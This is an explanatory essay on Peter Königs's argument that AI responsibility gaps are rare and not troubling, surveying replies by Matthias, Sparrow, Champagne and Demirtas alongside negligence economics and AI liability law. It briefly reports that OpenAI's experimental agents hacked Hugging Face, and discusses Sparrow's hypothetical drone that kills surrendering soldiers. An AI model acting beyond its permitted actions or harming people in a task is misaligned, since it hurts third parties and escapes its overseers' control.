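# Peter Königs on AI and responsibility gaps

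## Who is Peter Königs, and what is a responsibility gap?

A responsibility gap arises when an autonomous system causes harm and, because of its autonomy, nobody can fairly be blamed. In this literature, an autonomous system is a machine that acts in complex settings without concrete human instructions for each decision, such as a self-driving car or a weapon that picks its own targets. Philosophers have debated since 2004 who is to blame when a machine that learns causes harm that nobody intended or could have predicted in detail.

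Peter Königs is a philosopher at TU Dortmund University in Germany. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he argued that it is unclear when responsibility gaps occur, and that they need not trouble us much if they do. He calls his opponents, who hold that gaps occur and are a serious problem, responsibility gap pessimists. The argument he was answering emerged in the 2000s, first about civilian machines and then about weapons.

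### How a maker loses control of a machine

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from ordinary machines, for which the division of blame is fairly clear. An operator who uses a machine as the manufacturer specified is responsible for what happens, unless the machine departs from the specification, in which case the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns the house down while using a candle in the normal way has only himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because nobody expects candles to explode. Control passes from the manufacturer to the operator because the operator can learn from the manual, or in the case of candles from common knowledge, how the product will behave.

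The idea of a responsibility gap rests on the principle that a person is responsible for an outcome, and can be blamed for it, only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between actions in light of them. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and there is no one else to blame, so society absorbs the loss through means such as taxation and insurance, as it does with other accidents.

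So cases with nobody to blame are not new, but Matthias claimed that learning machines would produce them regularly. His best-known example is an elevator system in a tall office building that adjusts itself based on the building's traffic to cut waiting times. One day it leaves an important executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, and the delay costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed the parameters of its own program since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted or prevented this wait. A manual normally gives the operator control over a machine, but no manual can list what this elevator will learn after it is installed, so she never had that control.

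Two features of the technology limit how many errors a manufacturer can prevent by testing more carefully. The first is that a neural network has no list of rules to inspect. In an old-fashioned expert system, a program built from explicit rules, an engineer can find a bad rule and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical connection strengths, and engineers find out what it has learned by feeding it test inputs and watching the results. The second feature is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to how they turn out. If it keeps learning while in service, it may no longer behave as it did when it was tested last month. For example, if there is a week-long conference on floor 34, a good elevator system will learn to park idle elevators there and will have to unlearn the habit a week later. It does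 both by trial and error, so even a better programmer could not have removed all the errors.

The manufacturer could not foresee this particular wait, but surely could foresee that a system that learns by trial and error will occasionally strand somebody. Matthias addresses this only briefly, in a footnote. He argues that a statistical fact, such as 97 percent of elevators running within 1 percent of their best performance, does not guarantee against error and so is no useful answer to the question of responsibility. Yet people often deserve blame for running a risk whose exact outcome they could not foresee, as a drunk driver does even though he does not know whom he will hit. In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warning, but he treats that as a separate issue. Much of the later criticism, including Königs's,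 starts from roughly this objection about foreseeable risk.

Matthias did not want to ban learning machines. He thought that traffic control, planetary exploration and automated diagnosis were too complicated for simpler programs, and that most people would not give them up. He concluded that moral practice and the law would have to find a way to deal with the gap.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

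*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) drew a harsher conclusion about weapons. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, asks the reader to imagine a pilotless aircraft directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. There was no malfunction or targeting error. The aircraft had reasons, in whatever sense a machine can have them. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear who should stand trial when the aircraft does it.

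The programmers are the obvious first candidates, and they are to blame if they were negligent. Sparrow gives two reasons not to blame them if they were careful. They may have told the buyers that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle has taken on that risk. His more important reason is that a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, which is part of what it means to call it autonomous. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

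Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery to fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed in 2007. He thinks the comparison with artillery fails once a weapon really selects its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the weapon does but do not determine it. Punishing the officer would mean punishing him for a decision he did not control.

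The remaining candidate is the machine. On Sparrow's account, being morally responsible means being a fit object of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. Punishment has to make its object suffer in a way that could move us. If we learned that we had punished the wrong robot, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it something. Switching a machine off or docking its wages falls well short of that. He doubts that any machine will ever meet the standard. One that did would be a moral person whose destruction mattered as much as a soldier's death, so the military would lose its main reason for building it, which was to spare soldiers.

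The nearest human parallel is the child soldier. Children can make decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control what they do, but they understand too little about the morality of their actions to bear the blame. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. Since he also holds that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. He accepts that having a human approve every shot would avoid the problem for a while. But combat is getting faster and enemies can jam or destroy the communication links, so armies would come under pressure to stop requiring human approval.

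Sparrow's argument relies less on unpredictability than the elevator argument does. Matthias's case rests mostly on unpredictability, but for Sparrow that is not enough to excuse the officer, who remains responsible for a weapon that sometimes goes astray, as with artillery. Sparrow excuses the officer because the weapon itself made the decision, though he admits that the sense in which it could have decided otherwise remains somewhat mysterious. His argument by elimination therefore needs a machine that is independent enough to displace the officer but not enough of an agent to be responsible itself. Anyone who doubts that such a machine is possible will hold a human responsible instead.

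In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher considered harm caused by robots in everyday life. Drawing on psychological research, he argued that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment. In many robot cases, he argued, nobody will deserve it, because the robot lacks the necessary mental capacities and its makers did not intend the harm and were not reckless or grossly negligent. He called this mismatch a retribution gap and warned that it could lead people to pick scapegoats or lose trust in the law.

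### What exactly is missing

"Responsibility" has several meanings, and a good part of the debate depends on which one a writer has in mind. Danaher uses the case of a drunk driver who hits a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, deserves blame for it, has to pay compensation and goes to prison. Human wrongdoers tend to be responsible in all of these ways at once, but with robots one kind of responsibility can be present without the others.

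Königs takes the dispute about responsibility gaps to be mainly about accountability, which means being a fair target of blame or praise. He separates it from moral liability, which is a moral duty to compensate the victim of damage one has caused. Legal liability depends on the law of a particular country, which a legislature can change. He thinks the law on compensation should follow what is just, so the moral question comes first. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so it is hard to tell whether the problem in the case of the executive on the 34th floor is that nobody can be blamed or that nobody owes the executive compensation.

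The difference matters in practice because the law already has ways to compensate victims. In an ordinary negligence claim, as Danaher explains, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and many legal tests ask whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. An injury caused by behaviour that a robot learned after leaving the factory may not meet that test. But lawmakers can impose strict liability, which makes a company pay whether or not it was at fault. They can also hold one party liable for what another does, or set up an insurance fund. None of these measures makes anyone blameworthy. An elevator company could compensate every stranded executive under strict liability and still have done nothing wrong, so a gap in accountability can remain even when every victim is compensated.

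The problem of many hands is also distinct from a responsibility gap. It is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. It can arise without autonomous machines, and philosophers have discussed it in connection with climate change. Big engineering teams make it worse, and Danaher counts them among the factors that dilute the blame for what robots do. Königs keeps the problem out of his argument by imagining a vehicle that one engineer designs, programs and operates alone, so the number of contributors cannot explain any puzzle about blame. He also insists that failing to work out who is to blame, or how much, is different from a true responsibility gap, in which nobody is to blame. Better evidence might help with the former.

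### Where philosophers stand

The most common examples are weapons, self-driving cars and medical systems. Opinions on responsibility gaps fall into roughly four groups. Matthias and Sparrow think the gaps are real and serious.

Others think people can close these gaps. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, uses the military chain of command to determine who is responsible for a robot's actions. That may work for armies, but Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, points out that other uses of AI have no one in a comparable role, and gives the example of self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably predict. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines a different proposal, that certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so.

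A third camp denies that there are any gaps, though its members do so for different reasons. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace the split to an older dispute in the theory of responsibility. On one view, whether someone is responsible depends on facts about that person, such as how much control she had, and our reactions ought to follow those facts. Johannes Himmelreich reasons this way when he argues that a commander who cannot control a particular harm still controls the risk of it. On the other view, which many philosophers find in P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", our practices of resenting, blaming and praising are what make people responsible. Those practices are flexible, and Daniel Tigard concludes that they can cope with new technology. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, in *Artificial agents* (2024), go further and call the concept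 of a responsibility gap incoherent. They prefer to talk about "control gaps", in which the control an agent has does not match the control it morally ought to have.

Königs belongs to none of these camps. He defines a gap as a case where nobody is responsible because the system is autonomous. He allows that such cases may exist but doubts that they matter much. Oimann and Tollon treat him as an exception to their scheme because, they say, he recasts the debate as one about how hard it is to determine how responsible somebody is. This slightly overstates his position, since he takes the difficulty seriously but says outright that it does not amount to a genuine gap.

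### From toleration to technology

Königs took up machines as a subject fairly late. According to TU Dortmund's *Prof. Dr. Peter Königs*, he studied philosophy and politics in Tübingen, Cambridge and Paris, where he spent a year at Sciences Po, and received his doctorate from Tübingen in 2018. He then held postdoctoral posts at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, RWTH Aachen and the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management, followed by an assistant professorship in Utrecht. According to TU Dortmund's *Peter Königs*, he has been an assistant professor of practical philosophy there since 1 September 2023, with a focus on the challenges of new technologies.

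Much of his early work is about toleration, including a 2015 article on the philosopher Pierre Bayle. Around 2018 he was writing mostly on moral psychology, for instance on whether neuroscience has any bearing on ethics. He turned to technology in 2020 through the topic of state surveillance, and in 2022 he published articles on responsibility gaps, techno-optimism and government surveillance. In the responsibility gaps article, Königs refers to his 2013 paper on punishment and retribution to explain why he doubts that retribution is morally permissible at all. This doubt made him unlikely to be much troubled by Danaher's worry that the desire for retribution will be frustrated.

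## Why does Königs think responsibility gaps need not worry us?

Königs challenges pessimists to show when responsibility gaps occur and why anyone should mind if they do. He thinks nobody has done either. Pessimists need to do both, because responsibility gaps are a problem only if they exist and are bad.

### What counts as a gap

Königs defines a responsibility gap by two conditions, which are each necessary and together sufficient. The first, No Responsibility, is that an autonomous system does something for which nobody is responsible, whether programmer, manufacturer, operator or the system itself. The second, Autonomy, is that nobody is responsible because the system is autonomous.

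No Responsibility is the claim that blaming anyone would be unfair, whether or not people do blame someone. If gaps were only a flaw in our habits of blaming, we could close them by changing those habits, but the pessimists fear that nobody deserves blame. Autonomy excludes cases where nobody is responsible for a reason unrelated to the machine. For example, if human beings have no free will, nobody is responsible for what a self-driving car does, but the reason has nothing to do with the car.

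Some writers add a third condition, Demand, which is that people want to hold somebody to account. Danaher's retribution gap includes it. Königs treats it as optional, because we can ask whether a gap exists, and whether it matters, even if nobody wants to hold anyone to account. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer use a stronger version, which requires that holding somebody responsible be appropriate even though there is nobody to hold responsible. Königs accepts this usage as legitimate, but it makes every gap a problem by definition. He says that if we adopted it, his thesis would be that there are no gaps. So some of the disagreement over whether gaps exist is about how to define "gap".

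### The negligent engineer

Königs uses a case he calls Negligent Engineer to examine when gaps occur. An engineer builds a highly autonomous vehicle, such as a car or a drone. Once it sets off, she cannot control it or predict precisely what it will do. She makes no effort to work out what might go wrong or to reduce the risks. The vehicle makes a mistake and injures some bystanders.

Königs expects us to judge the engineer responsible, because she should have done more to foresee and limit the danger. This judgment is an intuition about a case, but it is hard to resist. She has the same defence as Matthias's elevator manufacturer, that the machine acted on its own and that she could not have predicted this particular accident, but it does not excuse her. If she had known that the risk was high and sent the vehicle out anyway, she would be reckless and more clearly to blame. If she had wanted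 to hurt the bystanders, nobody would question her responsibility.

Königs derives from this what he calls the plausibility constraint, that gaps can arise only where the harm is not due to carelessness or malice. Most pessimists would probably accept it. Danaher is a partial exception, since he holds that mere negligence does not make someone deserve retribution. Königs replies that if negligent people are blameless, they are blameless whatever equipment they use. The machine's autonomy would not be what excuses them, so the case would fail the Autonomy condition.

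The constraint creates a dilemma for pessimists. Königs asks what kind of conduct would be blameworthy if it led a conventional machine to cause damage but is blameless, other things being equal, when it leads an autonomous system to cause the same damage. A pessimist who rejects the constraint can answer that autonomy excuses everything. But then a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon in order to kill civilians is blameless, and Königs knows of no promising defence of that view. A pessimist who accepts the constraint has to find cases where people took due care and are blameless because of the system's autonomy. Königs complains that nobody has said what these cases are.

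A case where everybody took due care and the machine did harm anyway meets No Responsibility, but it is not clear that it meets Autonomy. If a cable in an ordinary elevator snaps because of a flaw that no inspection could have found, nobody is to blame for that either, and we call it an accident. Due care is the effort people can reasonably be expected to make to foresee and reduce risk, so the standard already allows for machines that are hard to predict. The pessimist needs a case where people are excused because the machine is autonomous, rather than because they took due care.

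Sparrow's aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers is a better candidate for a responsibility gap. A human pilot who did the same would be guilty, so replacing him with a machine seems to remove the guilty party. Johannes Himmelreich uses this comparison to define a gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what the machine did, but a human who had done it would have been. Königs objects that the comparison is too vague, because for any outcome we can imagine one human who would be responsible for it and another who, for some reason, would not. This objection works against the general definition, but less well against Sparrow's example, which stipulates that the aircraft knew the situation, made no error and had bad reasons. A pessimist can therefore describe a gap, though it remains open whether any machine could fit the description.

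### Would gaps reward carelessness?

For the rest of the article Königs assumes that gaps occur and asks what would be wrong with them. The worry he finds most intuitive is that people will stop being careful if nobody can hold them responsible. Sparrow feared that war crimes prosecutions would become pointless, with disastrous effects on how armies fight. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a similar worry about the incentives of the people who design, regulate and operate the systems.

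Königs distinguishes three things that might deter people from carelessness: blame, a duty to compensate the victim, and punishment. For each one, the pessimist argues that it is unjust to impose it on people who are not responsible, and that we ought not to do what is unjust, so makers and users of autonomous systems would have one fewer reason to take care. The argument is about the deterrents people may justly face, which can differ from the ones they actually face.

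Königs uses the plausibility constraint to answer all three versions of the worry. We want to deter careless and malicious people, and they never fall into a gap. An engineer who skips the safety tests is at fault for what happens, so it is just to blame her, make her pay compensation and punish her. An engineer who took due care may fall into a gap, but she did nothing that we needed to deter.

Königs also objects to the versions of the worry about compensation and punishment. It is close to a tautology that blaming people who are not blameworthy is unjust, but the same is not true of making them pay. Strict liability requires people to pay even when they are not blameworthy, and it may apply to AI developers in certain cases, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The law does not settle what is just, but strict liability makes it hard to treat "no compensation without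 blame" as obvious.

The same reasoning is more open to objection when applied to punishment. Königs suggests it might be justifiable to punish careless or malicious people as a deterrent even if they were somehow not blameworthy. Many people think punishing the blameless is wrong however well it deters others. Königs does not need to settle that dispute, though, because he has already argued that careless and malicious people are blameworthy.

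Königs also considers whether gaps are bad simply because people want somebody to blame when nobody is blameworthy. He thinks this frustrated desire hardly justifies so much alarm, and he finds it odd to wish there were more blameworthy people so that those who want to blame someone could do so.

### Must someone be responsible for every death in war?

Sparrow's main objection rests on his requirement that someone be responsible for the deaths in a war, not on incentives. He counts this requirement as part of jus in bello, the moral rules for conduct within a war. He exempts accidents, which happen in every war, and objects to types of weapon for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. He thinks the requirement also partly explains what is wrong with anti-personnel mines, since nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill.

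Königs finds two different arguments here. According to one of them, the ordinary rules of war cannot even apply unless someone is responsible. There are three widely accepted rules:

- Discrimination: armies must distinguish military targets from civilians and intentionally attack only the former.
- Proportionality: harm that an army foresees but does not intend must be proportionate to the military advantage.
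- Necessity: an army must use the least harmful means that is feasible.

Königs points out that an army can obey or break the principles of distinction, proportionality and necessity whether or not anyone is responsible for what its autonomous weapons do. If the weapons hit only military targets, cause no disproportionate harm and use the mildest means available, the army has complied with all three. If they bomb a crowded market, the attack is wrong because it kills civilians, and finding an officer to blame would not make it any less wrong.

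Königs seems right about compliance, but his claim about violation is less obvious than he suggests, because the rule of discrimination is about intentional attacks. If no human intended to bomb the market and the weapon cannot intend anything, it is unclear whether anyone broke the rule or whether the bombing was more like a rockslide. Sparrow may have had something like this in mind when he wrote that applying the rules requires identifying the people whose actions they govern.

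The other argument treats responsibility as a separate rule, alongside discrimination, proportionality and necessity. Sparrow bases this rule on respect for the enemy's humanity, which he thinks also underlies the other three. He argues that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, or could be held responsible for it, we treat them like vermin. Königs gives three replies.

Königs first says that sending a message of respect matters much less than the other things at stake in war. He thinks that if we had to choose between giving up autonomous weapons to express respect and saving one human life, we should obviously save the life. Respect is therefore a weak reason against the weapons, but it could still decide the matter if they saved nobody.

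Königs next replies that an army can show respect in other ways, such as putting up monuments to the people its weapons killed or having its commanders observe an occasional minute of silence. He adds that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons. He cites Jenkins and Purves (2016), who in their own *Robots and Respect* dispute that autonomous weapons differ morally from accepted ones in the attitude they convey.

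Whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians is an empirical question, and Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) argues that the answer depends on where armies use them. Sparrow thought machines might reliably identify military targets in air combat or anti-submarine warfare, where there are few civilians, but not in cities for the foreseeable future. Monuments also do little for the relatives of the dead, who Sparrow thinks are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Königs does not discuss the relatives. He could say that an army can tell them who sent the weapon and for what purpose, even if that person did nothing blameworthy, but that is only part of what Sparrow thinks they are owed.

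Königs's last reply is that killing without a responsible person is disrespectful only by convention, because people in our society happen to attach that meaning to it. He thinks that if there are weighty reasons to use the weapons, we should change the convention or ignore it. He says Sparrow himself admits the point. But in the 2016 article, Sparrow says that sending a robot to kill someone at all is disrespectful partly by convention, which is not quite the same as saying this about having nobody to hold responsible.

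Sparrow also has an answer to the idea that conventions matter little. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime even though it causes no suffering and societies differ on what counts as mutilation. The duty to respect the body remains even though convention fills in the details. Königs could reply that an army gains nothing important by mutilating corpses, whereas it might save lives with autonomous weapons. That reply seems fair, but it depends on the weapons saving lives. Sparrow concedes that relying on convention makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than their critics might prefer. By 2016 he also suspected that his earlier argument about responsibility needed a richer kind of autonomy than some of the weapons then being designed would have.

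Königs thinks his replies apply equally to the idea that a death caused by a self-driving car is disrespectful if nobody is responsible for it. He does not endorse autonomous weapons, and says there may well be other reasons to be wary of them.

### When nobody knows how much care is enough

Königs calls his conclusion "cautious optimism". He argues that there is little positive reason to believe in problematic gaps, but he does not claim to have shown that there are no gaps or that no gap could ever be a problem. He also concedes that it is hard to say what due care requires when a technology is new and unpredictable. The negligent engineer is an easy case because she made no effort at all, but it is much harder to say how much testing would have been enough or which risks she could reasonably have been expected to anticipate.

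So we will blame some people too much and others too little, which Königs calls responsibility injustice. This is not a responsibility gap, since there may well be someone to blame. It also exists without AI. For example, he asks how careful engineers would have to be before trying geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) to be blameless if it went wrong. He rejects avoiding false accusations by never holding anyone responsible, and thinks we should get as close to the right answer as we cautiously can.

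But this concession weakens his answer to the worry about incentives. He shows that it would be just to hold careless people responsible, but not that they will expect anyone to do so. A company that doubts a court could prove it careless may cut corners even though it would be to blame.

Economists have studied this problem in ordinary negligence law. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modelled a company that must decide how much risk to take before it knows where a court will draw the line. Call the amount of risk *x*. The company gains *B(x)* from it, and other people can expect to lose *L(x)*. The best level for society as a whole is *x\**, where a little more risk would benefit the company exactly as much as it would cost everyone else. Let *F(x)* be the chance that the court's limit turns out to be lower than *x*, in which case the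 company has to pay for all the harm. Its expected profit is then *B(x) − F(x)L(x)*. At *x\**, a small increase in risk changes that profit at the rate

[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)

where a prime means the rate of change. If the result is positive, the company does better by taking more risk than is good for society. If it is negative, the company does better by being more careful than it should be. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the company expects to get away with. The part after it is the cost of making a bad verdict more likely.

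Suppose, for example, that a company at *x\** can expect to cause $10 million of harm and has a 60 percent chance of losing in court, so it expects to pay $6 million. Dropping a safety test would save it $1 million and raise the expected harm to $11 million. If dropping the test also raises its chance of losing to 61 percent, it expects to pay $6.71 million. The increase of $0.71 million is less than it saves, so it drops the test. If its chance of losing rises to 70 percent instead, it expects to pay $7.7 million, an increase of $1.7 million, so it keeps the test. It may even add tests that cost more than the harm they prevent.

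Unclear standards can therefore weaken deterrence or make it too strong, depending on how much each additional precaution improves the company's chances in court. If the standard is very unclear, one more test probably makes little difference to the verdict, so the company has a reason to skimp. Calfee and Craswell also considered a rule under which a careless company pays only for the harm beyond what a lawful level of risk would have caused. Under that rule, uncertainty never leads to too much care, and it leads to too little whenever the company has some chance of escaping liability. The model assumes that companies care only about expected profit, so a company that fears a scandal may be more careful than the model predicts.

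The law on AI is still unclear in roughly this way. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, released one on harm caused by AI. The statement supports something like the plausibility constraint. As Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises it, negligence law can apply to AI, and a court is likely to hold a careless user liable for foreseeable harm. But HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* lists difficulties the taskforce saw in judging whether someone took reasonable care. Software may have developed through processes opaque even to its makers, and it may cause harm in a way a reasonable programmer would have struggled to predict. Precedent offers limited help because few cases have reached the courts, as 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce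 Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) points out.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an example of a dispute about due care. The state sued in November 2026 after the company's experimental agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huo reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. The Straits Times reports in *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) that OpenAI answered that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". That could mean reasonable precautions do not yet prevent such attacks, or that the whole industry is careless. If California is right, OpenAI should have known better and there was no responsibility gap. But until a court decides, other companies cannot learn from the lawsuit how much security would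 have been enough.

Clearer standards would help. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers could defend themselves by showing that they followed an accepted industry standard. This would give them a reason to follow the standard, but no reason to do more. Strict liability would avoid the question of due care. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, *F* is always 1, and the company does best by choosing *x\**. Königs can accept this rule, since he doubts that it is unjust to make blameless people pay. But strict liability would not help us assign blame, because we would still have to work out whether anyone had been careless.

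## How have other philosophers answered him?

The most direct reply to Königs is Marc Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025). Champagne, a philosopher at Kwantlen Polytechnic University, argues that nobody can accept that responsibility gaps exist and also be unconcerned about them. He compares a responsibility gap that concerns no one to a calamity that bothers no one. A hurricane far out at sea may do no harm, but calling it a calamity implies that people suffered from it. He thinks the term "responsibility gap" likewise implies that something is wrong, so pessimists only have to show that gaps exist, not explain why they are bad.

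### Are gaps bad by definition?

Champagne supports this by looking at the words "responsibility" and "gap" separately. We praise and blame people in the hope that they will behave better, so he considers the ability to assign responsibility good and its absence bad. The word "gap" is only a metaphor for something missing. Matthias could have called it "the responsibility problem" instead, and in his next sentence he does call it a problem. If that name had caught on, nobody could have said that the responsibility problem exists but is not a problem.

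The comparison with calamities is weaker than it looks. Königs does not deny that every responsibility gap involves harm and is bad in that respect. The dispute is about whether the harm is worse because nobody is to blame. If lightning kills a hiker, the death is terrible, but few people would say it would have been better if somebody had been to blame. It is bad when somebody is responsible and we cannot find them, but in a responsibility gap there is nobody to find.

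Champagne also compares autonomous robots to sociopaths, because blame moves neither of them, and says he could not be indifferent if he learned that another sociopath lived in his neighbourhood. But people fear a sociopath because of what he might do. If they knew that he was less dangerous than everyone else on the street, they would have much less reason to mind that he cannot feel guilt.

Königs can reply, as he does in a footnote about other definitions that make every gap a problem, that if gaps are defined that way, there are none. Champagne quotes this reply and says he would count a switch to it as progress. So even if Champagne's objection succeeds, Königs only has to change his wording, and can keep everything he says about blame, deterrence and war.

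Champagne also overstates Königs's position. He describes Königs as holding that gaps exist and are not a problem, but in the passages he quotes, Königs says only that gaps "may indeed arise" and that he does not categorically deny them. The objection still has some force, because it would be odd to say that something bad by definition would be harmless if it occurred. But Königs would have little to retract, since he never affirmed that there are gaps.

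As a fallback, Champagne argues that the gap is at least a philosophical problem, like the mind-body problem, since Königs thought it worth a whole article. Königs could readily agree, because a philosophical puzzle is not a reason to stop building machines.

### Does autonomy cut the link to the maker?

Champagne's other objection is more serious, because it challenges the plausibility constraint. Königs says the negligent engineer should have done more to foresee and limit the danger. Champagne answers that nobody can do this for a truly autonomous machine, any more than parents can foresee and limit what their adult children do. By "truly autonomous" he means that the machine makes its own decisions, in a sense close to free will, and that the manufacturer has no input into the particular act. He concludes that the makers are not to blame for what such a machine does, since people deserve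 blame only for what they cause. If it spontaneously murdered innocent people, he says, it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it.

So Champagne seems willing to say that autonomy excuses even careless makers, which Königs thought nobody could plausibly defend. But Königs has a weaker kind of autonomy in mind. The engineer in his example can't predict exactly what her vehicle will do, but she could find out what kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Champagne accepts that machines have such tendencies. He says an AI elevator will tend to keep waits short and an AI soldier will tend to pick correct targets, though either may surprise us on a given occasion. But if training gives a machine its tendencies, it matters a great deal whether Disney or the Taliban trained it, and a maker can be careless about which tendencies it has.

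It is also unclear which machines the objection covers. Champagne says nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions, which would make his argument about the future. Yet he relies on Matthias's elevator, which only adjusts its own program.

Someone has to release even a truly autonomous machine. Champagne asks us to imagine the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who decide for themselves where to fly. He doubts that we could hold a police officer responsible if one of them chose its own direction. Perhaps we couldn't, but we would surely blame whoever issued the gun knowing what the bullets were like.

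Champagne partly agrees with Königs. He wants people either not to release such machines or to accept publicly, in advance, that they will face the consequences. He thinks this pressure must come before release, because afterwards the makers can point out that they did not cause what the machine did. But if releasing a machine can be wrong because it may kill people, it is hard to see why the person who wrongly released it is not to blame when it does.

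*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, illustrates the point with a driver who knows she has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew the risk when she got in. Similarly, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon does not know which mistake it will make, but knows that it might kill civilians.

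Champagne could reply that a seizure is not a decision. The chapter's other example, an officer who arms a child soldier, avoids this reply because the child does decide. If the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible. Sparrow used child soldiers to argue the opposite, that the adults lack full control and so cannot bear all the blame. The chapter seems more convincing here, since arming a child is so reckless largely because the officer cannot fully control him.

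The chapter's conclusion is close to Königs's. According to the chapter, there may be a gap where nobody could have foreseen the harm, but this probably wouldn't be a moral tragedy. Programmers can often correct a fault without anybody being punished, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier even if nobody is to blame for his death. An article on AIhub, a website about AI, raises the practical concern that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who decided how to train it, what to let it do and where to use it.

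### Always a gap, or never one?

Königs complained that pessimists never say when gaps occur. In his doctoral dissertation, *Responsibility Internalism & Responsibility for AI*, Huzeyfe Demirtas (2023) answers that they always occur. He argues that how much blame people deserve depends only on facts about them, such as what they knew and what they chose to do, and not on what happens afterwards. Since whatever an AI system does is at most a consequence of something a person did, nobody is ever responsible for it.

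Demirtas argues that people cannot be to blame for all the consequences of their actions. Suppose you turn on the light in your room, and the switch is secretly connected to a torture machine next door. You are not to blame for the torture, and the natural explanation is that you neither expected it nor should have. But if expectations are what matter, it is irrelevant whether the expected harm actually happens. One could insist that people are to blame for harm that is both expected and actual, but Demirtas thinks this asserts that outcomes matter without explaining why. He dismisses this option too quickly. A car needs both fuel and a battery to start, and blame for a death might likewise require both a guilty mind and an actual death. Demirtas adds that even if blame requires both, there would be a responsibility gap whenever AI did something unexpected.

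He does not find any of this alarming. Suppose a soldier sends out a drone, which mistakes a non-combatant for a threat and kills him. If she took every reasonable precaution, the death was a terrible accident. If she skipped the inspections, she is to blame for sending the drone, exactly as much as if it had killed nobody. So it can still be just to punish her. She may also owe the victim's family something, because people can have duties without being to blame. For example, if you take somebody's property by mistake, you have to give it back.

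Demirtas also denies that AI creates a new kind of problem. He points out that a careful soldier's arrow can kill the wrong person too, and nobody concludes that armies must give up arrows. Champagne objects that this comparison overlooks what is special about autonomy, because an arrow goes astray when something goes wrong, whereas an autonomous machine can do something terrible while working as intended. Demirtas had already considered a similar objection and replied that it is unclear why this difference should affect the responsibility of the people who build or use the machine. He seems right at least about careless users, since a soldier deciding whether to launch a weapon should ask how likely it is to kill the wrong person, whatever the cause.

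Demirtas reaches a similar conclusion to Königs, but about cases that Königs would not count as gaps. On Königs's definition, a gap occurs only if nobody is responsible because the machine is autonomous. Demirtas thinks nobody is responsible because outcomes never affect blame, whether a machine or an arrow causes them. Demirtas lists Königs among those who deny or doubt that there are gaps, while Champagne reads him as affirming them. Demirtas's position also implies, as Königs's does not, that a drunk driver who kills a child is no more to blame than one who was just as drunk and got home safely, which many people find hard to believe.

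Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that gaps never occur, because the idea contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine did, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame somebody. But nobody can have a reason to do something impossible, so it must be possible to blame somebody. This argument works only if gaps are defined as cases in which blame is fitting. Königs doesn't define them that way, so he can accept the argument and keep his own view.

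Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also partly support Königs against Sparrow, who compared an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers with a human pilot. They think an adult human is the wrong comparison. If the machine cannot respond to moral reasons, it is more like a young child, and it does not trouble us that young children deserve no blame. They add that someone can be to blame indirectly. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly, but he is to blame for getting into the car. Likewise, a company that deliberately used a machine to escape blame would be to blame for doing so.

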